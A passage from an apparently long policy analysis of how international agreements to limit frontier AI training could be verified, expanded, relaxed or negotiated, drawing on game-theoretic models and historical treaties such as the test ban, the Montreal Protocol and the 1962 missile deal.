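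The evaluators are now producing similar evidence about inspections. After the Hugging Face break-in, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI over several visits. According to Mother Jones, they had so much material that they relied heavily on AI agents to analyse it, and warned that the agents had much worse judgement than human researchers. Treaty drafters can learn from this that a week's visit is too short and that inspectors will need their own experts and computing power. The disputes over redactions and interviews show which other clauses a treaty would need.

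But a duty that works between a company and an evaluator it has chosen may fail between hostile governments. The Chinese government would not accept METR's word that an American developer was obeying a limit, and the American government would be just as sceptical of an evaluator picked by a Chinese company. Even METR cannot see Anthropic's model architecture, and a foreign inspector would presumably see less.

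The pledges also provide little evidence about whether a strict limit is workable. Anthropic now waits 14 days before it lets a new frontier model help with research on future models, except for safety work. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI* that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. So Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long if its American rivals had to do the same. The shorter wait may show how to separate safety research from other research, but it won't show what happens when waiting starts to weaken a company's competitive position. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day Amodei published the plan, which suggests that investors were not alarmed by a short delay.

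### Or do they delay binding rules?

The history of genetic engineering supports both claims. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Two years later the US National Institutes of Health issued rules for the research it funded, based largely on what the scientists had worked out among themselves. Congress considered several bills in 1977 to extend controls to private companies. Many scientists lobbied against them, and none passed.

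Voluntary programmes can also achieve little. The management scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox found in 2000 that members of the American chemical industry's safety programme were reducing their pollution more slowly than non-members. At the time, the programme had no outside checks or penalties. The White House Accord requires an outside check but has no penalties either.

Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. Opponents of regulation can use the accord to argue that a law is unnecessary. But Trump opposed guardrails before anyone signed the accord, so there would probably be no federal law in 2026 even without it. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*, a law could become more likely under the new Democratic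 Congress, though Trump could veto it.

The argument that voluntary pledges delay legislation also looks weaker when the company making the pledge asks for a law. Amodei's November essay calls for compulsory risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that his plan would let the government block models it considered unsafe. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman who wants to ban superintelligence, answered that blog posts are nice but laws are better. Companies' support for legislation will face a harder test in 2027 if Congress takes up a bill and the accord's signatories must decide whether to lobby for it.

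### What companies can't settle among themselves

Companies can't bind a rival that refuses to join. Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, despite Hassabis's support for pacing. Google may well have trained them before September, and Anthropic also kept announcing stronger models that autumn. But nothing in the pledges would have let Anthropic object. If the other companies punished Google together, for instance by refusing to deal with it, they would probably face competition law problems again.

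New entrants are a similar problem. If the present leaders slowed down, investors would have more reason to fund a company that hadn't promised anything. Only a government can apply a rule to companies that don't exist yet, or has the authority to stop a newcomer from buying chips.

Chinese developers would gain most directly from a slowdown confined to the United States. Amodei says American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of them. Suppose each American developer trained two frontier models a year and waited 90 days after each. The waits would total about six months, which could erase a six-month lead in one year. The delay would set American developers back by at most that much, because their researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

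Companies could invite Chinese developers to join them, as Zhipu AI did in the Seoul commitments, but they can't offer Beijing the relief from American chip controls that it would probably want in return. Only Washington can ease those controls, and Amodei wants to keep them. According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI.

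## How can an agreement grow in stages without stalling?

Two governments, a group of willing states or a few companies could each start an agreement on frontier AI, but none of them could sustain a cap on training for long without others. The agreement would have to add members or obligations, and adding one can make it harder to add the other. A duty to report incidents might attract a hundred states, many of which would then oppose anything stricter, while a strict cap might start with three members and never attract more.

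### Why the fifth state leaves

Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many states can sustain an agreement when nobody can force them to join. In his model, each state either restrains itself or doesn't. If *z* states do, each of them gets *dz* − *c* and each of the others gets *bz*, where *c* is what a state loses by restraining itself, and *d* and *b* are what restrained and unrestrained states, respectively, gain from each restrained state.

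Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten identical states. A state that holds back loses 7 but gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 2. No state would hold back alone, because it would lose 7 to gain 2. If all ten hold back, each gains 10 × 2 − 7 = 13.

| Members | Each member gets | If one leaves, each of the others gets by carrying on | The leaver gets |
|---|---|---|---|
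| 4 | 1 | −1, so they stop | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1, so they carry on | 8 |
| 10 | 13 | 11, so they carry on | 18 |

Four states can sustain restraint because together they give each member 8, more than the 7 each gives up. If one left, the other three would give each other only 6 and would stop too, so the leaver would lose its net gain of 1. With five members, any one of them can leave and get 8 instead of 3, because the other four will still find restraint worthwhile. So the agreement shrinks to four members. The ten states then gain 52 in total, almost all of which goes to the six outsiders, compared with 130 if everyone took part.

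A higher cost makes the agreement larger but less valuable. If restraint cost 19, nine states would not continue without the tenth, since each would get only 18. All ten would therefore stay, but each would gain only 1. Barrett shows that this holds throughout his model, so nearly 200 states can sustain full cooperation only if the total gain from it is small.

Real states differ, and a training cap may need far fewer members than a climate treaty. But a country that stayed out of a four-member cap would be in the fifth state's position. It would benefit from the extra safety and could host developers that wanted to avoid the cap.

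Barrett concludes that keeping states in an agreement is harder than making members comply. The worst a member can do by breaking the rules is what it would do if it left, so a threat that prevents departures also prevents violations. This works only for violations that other members can detect, because a state that trains a model secretly keeps the benefits of membership until somebody notices.

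### Clauses that make every state decisive

A minimum participation clause can remove the fifth state's temptation to stay out. If the agreement binds nobody until all ten states have joined, a state that stays out gets 0, because no agreement takes effect. If it joins, it gets 13. The agreement needs every state, so each should join, and none has to wait for the others to join first. *Reaching for the Threshold* (2025), an article in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, presents these clauses as a response to uncertainty about whether other states will cooperate.

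But the other nine states may not carry out the threat. If one state refuses to join, they can rewrite the clause and go ahead, getting 11 each while the state that refused gets 18. If that state expects this, the clause gives it no reason to join. The same reasoning applies to the ninth state, the eighth, and so on, until only four are left, who would give up if they lost another. A rule that ends the agreement whenever a member leaves has the same weakness. In Barrett's terms, a threat isn't credible if the states that must carry it out would all rather renegotiate.

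The threat is easier to believe before the agreement takes effect, because the nine states can carry it out by doing nothing, whereas changing the clause would take new negotiations and perhaps new votes in their legislatures. Once the agreement is working, they would have to abandon something that benefits them to carry out the threat.

The threat to abandon restraint if one state leaves is also believable if partial restraint is worthless. Suppose restraint gives each state 20 if all ten hold back, and nothing otherwise. If one left, the other nine would be giving up 7 for nothing, so they would stop, and the leaver would lose its net gain of 13. A training cap looks like this to anyone who thinks that one uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger every country. States in this position mainly need to know that the others will do their part. Barrett makes a similar point about climate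 policy in Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. But a leader who thinks that breaking away would bring a country a lasting advantage might still leave.

### The test ban's list of 44 states

The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996 sets an unusually strict condition for taking effect. All 44 states named in the treaty must ratify it, and it enters into force 180 days later. These states all took part in the 1996 negotiations and had nuclear reactors for power or research. Russia, China and Britain did not want the ban to bind them unless it also bound India, Pakistan and Israel, and the list included those three without singling them out. India objected to the pressure, blocked the text at the Geneva conference and has never signed. Supporters then took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

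In 2025, nine of the 44 required states had still not ratified the treaty. India, Pakistan and North Korea had not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States had signed but not ratified, and Russia had withdrawn its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. The treaty was therefore not in force, even though more than 170 states had ratified it. Those states can hold conferences on how to speed up its entry into force, but they cannot waive the requirement for any of the 44.

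The treaty has had some effect anyway. Its signatories have built a network of more than 300 monitoring facilities, which detected all six of North Korea's tests. Between the treaty's opening for signature and the end of 2025, only India, Pakistan and North Korea announced nuclear tests. But on-site inspections, the strongest part of the treaty's verification, can't start until it enters into force.

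The clause that sets when a treaty takes effect can require ratification by states with a given share of the regulated activity, instead of by named states. The Montreal Protocol on ozone needed 11 ratifications from parties accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals. A training cap could take effect once states hosting 90% of the world's AI compute had ratified it. Only a state hosting more than 10% of that compute could then block the cap alone, though several smaller hosts could block it together.

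A threshold based on shares can still give one state a lot of power. The Kyoto Protocol could take effect only if developed countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's emissions ratified it. After the United States abandoned the protocol, it could not take effect without Russia. Russia ratified it in late 2004, a few months after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization.

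### How the ozone treaties added obligations

The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted in March 1985, required little of its members beyond research, monitoring and sharing information. Two months later, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 then required members to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the 1990s.

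Scientists then found stronger evidence that these chemicals were destroying the ozone layer. In 1990 the members agreed to phase them out completely by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996 for developed countries. In 2016 they added hydrofluorocarbons, which had replaced many of the original chemicals and which warm the climate.

The protocol has two procedures for tightening the rules. Members can vote by a two-thirds majority, subject to some further conditions, to speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the change then binds everyone without another ratification. They have always reached consensus, but a member considering blocking a change knows that the others could outvote it. Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The protocol also requires expert panels to review the evidence at least every four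 years, so members regularly face the question of whether to do more.

An agreement on frontier AI could use the same division. Members could lower a compute threshold by vote, since they had already accepted a limit in principle. A new kind of duty, such as a restriction on research, would need fresh consent. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body could change definitions and methods unless the Executive Council vetoed it. The council could also amend the agreement by consensus, without asking the other members to ratify. Amending this way would be faster than the Montreal procedure, but it would leave most members without a vote.

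A schedule for adding stricter rules may achieve little if members don't have to accept them. The Paris climate agreement asks its members for new emissions targets every five years. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) notes that by September 2025, only 57 of 194 members had submitted the targets due that February.

The ozone treaties grew under unusually favourable conditions. Barrett, in *Environment and Statecraft*, counts the Montreal Protocol among the few environmental treaties that have succeeded. Its members restricted trade with outsiders, and the chemical companies had substitutes to sell. The test ban also required more of its most important members, because some thought their security might depend on testing again. A low entry requirement helped the ozone treaties grow, but it would not have guaranteed the test ban similar success.

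### Starting with the most willing states

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, point out that many international organisations begin with far fewer members than their designers eventually want. They argue that this can be a deliberate and sensible choice. If the states most willing to cooperate form the organisation and admit others gradually, its rules can end up stricter than if all the states had negotiated together.

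Suppose seven states prefer strictness levels of 90, 80, 80, 50, 30, 20 and 10 on a scale from 0 to 100. If all seven negotiate and decide by majority, they settle on 50, the middle preference. If the three strictest states start alone, they settle on 80, and they can also require a two-thirds vote for any later change. Once the other four have joined, loosening the rule takes five of the seven votes, so the three founders can block it.

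If the founders set a strict rule, the other four states may not join. Suppose each state gains 55 from membership and loses an amount equal to the distance between the rule's strictness and the level it prefers. At a strictness of 50, all seven states would join. At 80, the states that prefer 50 and 30 would still join, but the last two would lose 60 and 70, so they would stay out. The founders would get a stricter agreement with five members instead of a looser one with seven.

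Something like this happened in European fishing. In June 1970, the six founding members of the European Community agreed to give one another's boats equal access to their waters, just as they were opening membership talks with Britain, Denmark, Ireland and Norway. The four applicants had rich fishing grounds but no say in the decision. Norway's voters rejected membership in 1972, partly because of the fishing rules. Britain, Denmark and Ireland joined in 1973 after winning temporary exceptions.

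Whether two absent states matter depends on what the agreement requires. An agreement to share testing methods would lose little without them, but a training cap might fail if one of them hosted a leading developer.

The countries that signed the September 2026 call could write strict rules for one another, but the United States and China would then be joining later on terms set by states with much less at stake. To make joining late easier, the founders could give newcomers extra time to comply, as the Montreal Protocol did for developing countries, or promise to reopen certain articles when a country that is home to a major AI developer applies to join. Either concession would give up some of the strictness the founders gained by starting without the United States and China.

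### Two plans for frontier AI

Scher and colleagues sketch six stages that begin with the two parties hardest to bring in, the United States and China. They present the stages as a hypothetical path rather than a recommendation.

1. The two leaders make a joint declaration, which includes a promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Both countries start tracking chips and studying verification.
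2. They open secure channels between senior officials and give each other confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and the data centres that run them. They also announce large training runs in advance. Other countries can begin to make voluntary disclosures.
3. They negotiate limits on training, chips and research, and test ways to check how chips are being used.
4. The full agreement takes effect.
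5. Governments use the time to work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, such as how to control it and how to avoid extreme concentrations of power.
6. They apply the solutions and allow superintelligence to be built safely.

By November 2026, the two governments had agreed on an incident channel, a stage-two step, but hadn't made the stage-one promise about cyberattacks. In a real negotiation, the two sides will probably take the steps in whatever order they can manage.

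Adding obligations gradually creates a risk in stage four, because some chips will be supervised before others. The plan brings the largest clusters (groups of linked chips) under supervision first. Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to reach the draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP.

| Size of cluster, in H100 chips or equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Deadline for supervision |
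|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

An owner who started a forbidden run when the agreement took effect would therefore have little or no time to finish it before supervision began. But a cluster of 100,000 chips could finish the run in less than three hours, so inspectors would have to be ready at the largest sites before the agreement took effect. The schedule also does nothing to stop developers from racing before then.

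Belfield would begin with the United States and its allies and build two institutions. The first is an International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would grow out of existing cooperation in five phases. National safety institutes would start by evaluating new models. In the second phase, which includes the joint tests of 2024 and 2025, they would set up ways to share data and test together. Governments would then turn the institutes' methods into common standards at the international AI summits. The agency would monitor compliance, at first by checking whether companies had published what they promised, and would eventually try out inspections of data centres.

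The other institution is a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would first give every advanced AI chip an identity number and record its owners in a registry. Belfield thinks reports from just six companies could be enough to start the registry: Nvidia, the chipmaker TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Members would then hold the last recorded owner responsible for a missing chip and audit owners at random.

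After that, they would require security features on the chips themselves. For example, a chip might have to answer a coded message, and the delay in its reply would reveal roughly where it was. Members would wait until the fourth phase before refusing to sell large quantities of chips to states that did not meet the agency's standards.

Belfield expects China to stay outside the agency at first, because of its rivalry with the United States, its objections to chip controls and Western fears of spying. But any state that later met the standards could buy chips again, which would give China a way to regain access that today's export controls don't offer. He concedes that some countries might still resent the agreement as a hierarchy, as they do the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They would have reason to, since the founders would have written the standards before anyone else could apply.

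The slow pace is a more serious problem. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and its members took about 13 years from its founding to agree on a model for full inspections. Belfield says that building the institutions he proposes could take years or decades. If frontier AI becomes dangerous much sooner, the early phases may be all that exists. The registry would still be useful, because governments negotiating a cap in a hurry would need to know where the chips were.

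### What should trigger the next stage?

Neither plan specifies what evidence would justify moving from one stage to the next. Without an agreed test, a government that has lost interest can always say the time isn't right. The table lists some possible tests, using obligations from both plans.

| Next obligation | Evidence the parties could ask for |
|---|---|
| Yearly reports on systems and data centres | The incident channel has carried real warnings, including some that embarrassed the sender |
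| Advance notice of training runs | The reported data centres match satellite images, electricity use and chip sales, and no government has used the reports to enforce export controls |
| A binding cap | In trials, inspectors catch staged violations early enough to stop a run |
| Refusing chips to states that don't meet the standards | A country on poor terms with the founders has passed the inspections and received its chips |

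Compliance with an easy stage is weak evidence that governments will comply with a hard one. Barrett cites an argument by Downs, Rocke and Barsoom that governments mostly keep their treaties because most treaties require little of them. The United States and China could run an incident channel perfectly for five years without showing that either would obey a cap. The staged violations in the table are a better test because they show whether inspectors could catch a government trying to cheat.

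The parties also have to decide what happens if they disagree about the evidence. If every stage needs unanimous approval, one government can stop the process, as any of the 44 can with the test ban. If the next stage begins automatically unless most members object, the process is harder to block, but cautious governments may refuse to join. The Montreal Protocol took a middle course, in which experts regularly reviewed the evidence and the members then decided. That would suit a change in a compute threshold, but the American and Chinese governments would probably insist on approving a first cap themselves.

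### Relaxing the limits and leaving

In a paper presented at a workshop in July 2026, Finke examines how a training cap might end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, that some other state might still develop frontier AI, and that members comply mainly to protect their reputations. None of the earlier weapons and environmental treaties Finke surveys states which achievements would end the treaty. They mostly provide for expiry or early withdrawal by a member.

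Finke judges possible conditions for raising the limit by four standards, in order of importance: whether they track the danger, how much freedom they leave governments, whether everyone can tell when they are met, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. A fixed end date is easy to verify, but it isn't tied to safety, and developers can prepare for it. A period without AI accidents is weak evidence about larger models, and anyone who wanted to keep the limit could stage an accident. Progress in safety research and in society's readiness tracks the danger best, but experts don't agree on how much progress would be enough.

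The proposed solution reverses the order of the Vienna ozone convention, whose members studied the problem before they limited anything. The cap would apply at once, and a new organisation would spend up to five years working out the conditions for relaxing it. Those conditions would have to cover AI that escapes control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the members couldn't agree on them after five years, they could extend the cap for two more years or let it end.

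A fixed compute cap would become less strict over five years if algorithms kept improving at the pace Ho and colleagues cite, tenfold every two years. By the end, a developer could train a model under the cap that would have needed about 300 times as much compute at the start. Members might therefore have to lower the cap just to keep it equally strict.

Finke would also let a member leave after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Members would need time to leave and stay ahead if a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit and started to build a data centre for them. Finke assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run. The notice period is four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took around that long. It is shorter than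 about 70% of the notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements.

Four months is enough only if the members notice the construction immediately. If they take two months to discover it, they are free to train only in month six, two months after the outsider's data centre is ready. They might still keep their lead, since the outsider then has to train its model. The calculation also depends on a high limit. Under the cap of 10^24 FLOP proposed by Scher and colleagues, an outsider with 1,000 chips could reach the limit in 12 days and could probably house the chips in an existing building. Good monitoring of chips outside the agreement would solve both problems, and Finke notes that the estimate assumes no such monitoring.

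Scher and colleagues propose an agreement that is much harder to leave. It has no end date, and a member that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. If it tries to build superintelligence after leaving, the others may still act against it, with force as a last resort. These terms would reassure the remaining members, but they would also make governments more hesitant to join. A country that had decided to leave might also refuse to hand over or disable its hardware first.

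The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, instead let any member end it for everyone after about 14 years by giving two years' notice. As in the ten-state example, a member that left could not keep benefiting from the others' restraint. Japan still gave notice in 1934 because it no longer accepted a smaller fleet than Britain's and America's.

The two AI proposals also differ in who benefits from a deadlock. Under Finke's rules, a government that wanted the cap to end could reject every proposed condition for five years and then refuse an extension. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the cap continues until the Executive Council agrees to relax it, so either the United States or China could keep it in place indefinitely. Finke suggests that a named group of members could approve the conditions if unanimity seems unlikely. The United States and China would presumably both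 insist on joining that group, and each might insist on a veto.

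## When does secrecy help a negotiation, and what does it cost?

Secrecy helps when negotiators would otherwise perform for an audience at home, or when a government could demand more if it knew that everyone else had already signed. The harm mostly comes later, when the people left out discover what happened. It can be severe if those people have to approve the agreement or carry it out.

Negotiators can hide that talks are taking place, what each side has offered, the order in which they approached the parties, and the final terms. They can hide one of these and disclose the others. For instance, Washington and Beijing have announced their talks on AI without publishing what they offer each other. Münster and Reisinger note that the European Commission disclosed the number of doses in its Covid-19 vaccine deals but kept the specific terms confidential. The EU's General Court ruled in 2024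 that the Commission should have given the public fuller access to the contracts.

In 1918, President Woodrow Wilson called for "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at". He soon explained that he wanted to end secret agreements but did not object to private discussions. At the Paris peace conference in 1919, he and the British and French leaders settled the main questions in private.

### Bargaining in front of an audience

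In *Open-door or closed-door* (2004), the political scientist David Stasavage considers a negotiator whose constituents aren't sure that she shares their interests. He argues that if they can watch her bargain, she has a reason to take a hard line to prove her loyalty, even when a softer offer would serve them better. She has less reason to posture if they see only the result, but they also find it harder to tell whether she fought for them.

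Suppose a negotiator can make a moderate proposal that is certain to bring her country a benefit of 6, or a tough one that has a 30% chance of bringing 10 and otherwise ends the talks. The tough proposal is worth only 3 on average. But if voters saw her make the moderate proposal, they might think she had sold out, and she would personally lose 4. The moderate proposal would then be worth only 2 to her, so she would choose the tough one, and the talks would fail 70% of the time. Behind closed doors, voters would see only the final deal and couldn't tell whether she had given in at once or pushed for more. If that reduced her personal loss to 1, the moderate proposal would be worth 5 to her, and she would make it.

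Secrecy also protects a bad negotiator. If she settled for 2 when she could have had 6, she could claim the other side refused to go higher, and voters couldn't check. So voters have more to gain from secrecy when they already have good reason to trust their negotiator.

Stasavage finds support for his model in eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and in the more recent dispute over opening the EU Council of Ministers' deliberations to the public. *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*, by John Fingleton and Michael Raith, reaches a similar result when voters doubt a negotiator's skill instead of her loyalty. Less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively in public to appear more skilled than they are.

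Openness can make the other side more willing to agree. In *Open- versus closed-door negotiations*, the constituents of one negotiator can end public talks after seeing an offer refused, so the other side risks more by refusing and does so less often. But this works only if the constituents can stop the talks. A Senate that can only vote on a finished treaty can't do this, although a hostile resolution during the talks might have some of the same effect.

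Rules that open meetings to the public may also just move the bargaining elsewhere. *Negotiating with your mouth full*, which uses data on informal breaks in EU Council negotiations from 1990 to 2019, argues that as formal meetings become more open, negotiators have reason to take sensitive and contested subjects to less visible settings. The public could then watch the official meetings and learn little about how the governments reached a compromise.

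### How a buyer gains by hiding the order

Secrecy can also change how the foreign parties bargain. *Fooling all of the people some of the time* (Thomas Noe and Jun Wang, 2004) studies a buyer who needs to buy from several sellers and can keep the order of her negotiations secret. The last seller can charge her a great deal, because the value of everything she has already bought depends on his agreement.

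A simplified example shows how hiding the order of a sponsor's visits helps her. She needs the consent of two governments. Both together are worth 100 to her, and one alone is worth nothing. She visits each government once and pays the first before she sees the second. At each meeting, a coin toss decides who names the price, and the other side can only accept or refuse. When the sponsor names the price, she offers almost nothing and the government accepts.

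If both governments know the order, the bargaining goes like this:

1. The second government knows that the sponsor can't recover what she paid the first, and that its own consent is now worth 100 to her. It asks for 100 whenever it names the price, which costs her 50 on average.
2. The sponsor expects to gain 50 from the second meeting, so she will pay the first government up to 50. It asks for that amount whenever it can, which costs her 25 on average.
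3. She keeps 100 − 50 − 25 = 25.

Now suppose she picks the order at random and neither government can find out which of them she visited first:

1. A government that asks for 100 will get it if it is second. If it is first, the sponsor will walk away, because she still has to pay the other one. Since both positions are equally likely, asking for 100 is worth 50 on average.
2. If both governments ask for 67, the sponsor accepts either way. Even at the first meeting, she expects to pay the other government only about 33 on average, and 67 + 33 = 100. A certain 67 is better for each government than an average of 50.
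3. She pays each government about 33 on average and keeps about 33.

The first government also gets more, 33 instead of 25. Only the second government loses, because it no longer dares to demand the full value of being last.

The sponsor has to vary the order unpredictably. In the example, a government that was more than two-thirds sure it was last would ask for 100 again, so a sponsor known for leaving the hardest party until the end would gain nothing from secrecy. Noe and Wang's result also requires the sellers' goods to be highly complementary, meaning they are worth much more together than separately. Under those conditions, they find that the buyer can do better in secret negotiations than in public ones, with no loss of efficiency. The best amount of uncertainty for the buyer falls as the sellers' combined bargaining power rises, though the example is too simple to show this.

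Hiding the order of negotiations conflicts with much of the usual advice on sequencing. If one government's signature would reassure another, the sponsor should get it first and show it to the second. She can't do that and also keep the second government unsure whether anyone has signed. So a secret order works better when governments care mainly about what they themselves get for signing, and a visible one is better when they follow each other's lead.

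### When confidentiality does not help

In *On the role of confidentiality and deadlines in bilateral negotiations* (2012), the economists Silvana Krasteva and Huseyin Yildirim model a buyer who visits two sellers in turn and can hide whether she has already made a deal. She never does worse by hiding it, but often she does no better.

If the two goods are substitutes, so that either would do, secrecy helps the buyer only when the sellers' offers expire quickly. Suppose a sponsor needs one country to host an inspection centre and two are interested. If both offers stay open for a month, she can compare them and make the countries compete, so she gains nothing from secrecy. She can't do this if each offer expires the day it is made, and then it helps her if a country is unsure what she has already agreed with the other.

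If the goods are complements, secrecy helps to the extent that sellers worry their combined prices will be too high. Krasteva and Yildirim find that this is likely when sellers have a lot of bargaining power, when offers expire quickly, or when the goods are only weak complements. The last condition seems to conflict with Noe and Wang's requirement of strong complements, but in Noe and Wang's model the buyer hides the order of the visits, while in Krasteva and Yildirim's the buyer hides what happened at the previous visit.

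Secret offers can prevent an agreement. In *Transparency, Complementarity and Holdout* (Roy Chowdhury and Sengupta, 2009), a buyer bargains with several sellers over many rounds. When she needs every seller and they can all see her offers, they can agree by the second round, and she can keep close to half the value. When each seller sees only the offer made to him, she gives up in the first round. Her threat to walk away is not believable, because she may have made private deals with the other sellers that give her a reason to stay.

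This problem can disappear if the buyer can get more than half the value without the last seller. An exchange of testing methods would probably meet that condition, but a training cap that needed both the United States and China would not. The sponsor of such a cap might do better to show each government what she has offered the other.

The order in which a negotiator approaches the other parties can also give away information if everyone can see it. *Information Acquisition and Strategic Sequencing in Bilateral Trading* (Krasteva and Yildirim, 2015) models a buyer dealing with two sellers, whose goods are worth 100 together and either 50 or nothing each alone. A buyer who knows the separate values tends to start with the more valuable good, so that the second seller has less power over her. The first seller can guess why she came to him first and may raise his price. If each good has a 60%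 chance of being worthless alone, the informed buyer expects to gain nothing, while a buyer known to be uninformed expects to gain 8. If the chance is 80%, the informed buyer does better, gaining about 6.5 on average compared with 2.

Krasteva and Yildirim suggest that a buyer could avoid sending this signal by letting the sellers choose their places in the order, or by leaving the schedule to someone who doesn't know the values. A sponsor of an AI agreement could do the same with the states that host data centres. This would be harder with the Netherlands, because everyone already knows how much its lithography machines matter.

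Negotiators can sometimes gain by hiding that one party has refused. Münster and Reisinger explain that when agents benefit from each other's deals, a principal can bargain with all of them at once to keep each from seeing whether another has refused. Each agent assumes that the other deal will go ahead, so the principal is in a stronger position if one negotiation fails. Lee (2022), in *Confidentiality and Competition in Concurrent Bargaining*, finds that a seller with several rival buyers may also gain by keeping past offers confidential. The buyers sometimes risk early losses to learn something their rivals don't know. A government with scarce chips to offer could be in a similar position to this seller.

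### The opening to China in 1971

In July 1971 Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, flew secretly from Pakistan to Beijing and held two days of talks with Premier Zhou Enlai. The United States did not then recognise China's communist government. Pakistan's president had carried messages between the two sides since the previous autumn, and his officials hid the trip by saying Kissinger had a stomach complaint.

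Nixon hid these talks from Congress, nearly all his allies and most of the State Department for about nine months. On 15 July he announced on television that he would visit China. Secrecy gave Taiwan's supporters in Congress no time to organise against the visit. It also let either government abandon the idea without embarrassment if the first meeting went badly.

Japan's government had supported American policy towards Beijing, even when this hurt it politically, but learned of the trip less than an hour before the broadcast. This badly embarrassed Prime Minister Eisaku Satō. His successor established diplomatic relations with Beijing in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did. Taiwan protested, and lost its seat at the United Nations in October 1971. A group of prominent American conservatives suspended their support for Nixon, and a Republican congressman ran unsuccessfully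 against him in the 1972 primaries.

Nixon could surprise Congress with his trip to China because a presidential visit needs no ratification. He also kept hiding some of what his envoy, Henry Kissinger, had offered. Kissinger had told Zhou that the United States would not support independence for Taiwan, but he wrote in his memoirs that they had mentioned Taiwan only briefly at that first session. The transcripts, declassified about thirty years after the trip, show a much longer discussion.

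### The missiles in Turkey in 1962

During the Cuban missile crisis, everyone knew that Washington and Moscow were negotiating, but President Kennedy hid one of the terms. On 27 October 1962 his brother Robert told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its 15 Jupiter nuclear missiles from Turkey within four or five months, and that the promise had to stay secret. Khrushchev, who had publicly demanded the same trade that morning, announced the next day that he would withdraw the Soviet missiles from Cuba.

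Only about nine American officials knew of the promise. Vice President Johnson, Congress, Turkey and the rest of NATO did not. Kennedy feared that the allies would think he had traded away their defence to protect his own country. The Turkish government had strongly opposed a trade, but in early 1963 it agreed to give up the missiles after the United States offered missile submarines in the Mediterranean instead. The last Jupiter missile was out of service by April.

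The secret lasted about twenty years, until several former officials acknowledged the promise in 1982. In 1989 Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy's speechwriter, admitted that he had cut mention of the explicit deal from Robert Kennedy's posthumous memoir.

Secrecy may have prevented a war, which counts heavily in its favour. But to keep the deal secret, the secretaries of state and defence told congressional committees in 1963 that there had been no deal. The press attacked Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the UN, as an appeaser for suggesting a similar trade during the crisis. Khrushchev's colleagues in the Soviet leadership knew of the promise, but he couldn't tell the public about the concession without endangering it, so the crisis looked like a Soviet defeat. For years, many Americans also believed that Kennedy had won by refusing to compromise.

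The promise was easy to hide because the American government could keep it almost on its own and could explain doing so by pointing out that the missiles were obsolete. Nobody had to change a law or tell private companies what to do.

### The channel through Oman

American and Iranian officials met secretly in Muscat, Oman, in July 2012 and again in March 2013. The meetings became more frequent after Hassan Rouhani took office as Iran's president that August. Iran was already negotiating in public about its nuclear programme with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. The American government hid the existence of these separate talks and much of what each side offered in them.

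The United States told Israel and its European partners about the channel around the end of September 2013, more than a year after the first meeting. Reporters revealed it on 24 November, the day Iran and the six powers announced an interim deal. A State Department spokeswoman had denied in February 2013 that any such talks were taking place.

France had a seat in the public talks, so it could press for changes as well as object. When negotiators met in Geneva in early November, its foreign minister, Laurent Fabius, publicly objected to a draft based largely on the secret talks. He wanted tighter limits on a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium, and the final deal, reached two weeks later, included stronger language on the reactor. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, called the deal a "historic mistake".

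In May 2015 Congress passed a law that gave it time to review any final nuclear agreement with Iran before the president could lift sanctions imposed by Congress. The Senate vote was 98 to 1. The law applied whether or not the agreement was legally binding. Congress did not block the final agreement, which was reached that July, but President Trump abandoned it in 2018.

Secrecy was not to blame for all of this. Netanyahu and most Republicans objected to the terms and would probably have opposed them however the talks had begun. The secret channel also let Iran and the United States explore a deal that neither could have discussed openly in 2012. France objected while the negotiators could still change the text. If it had learned of the channel only after the signing, it would have had to either accept terms it disliked or break publicly with its allies.

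### What the law allows governments to hide

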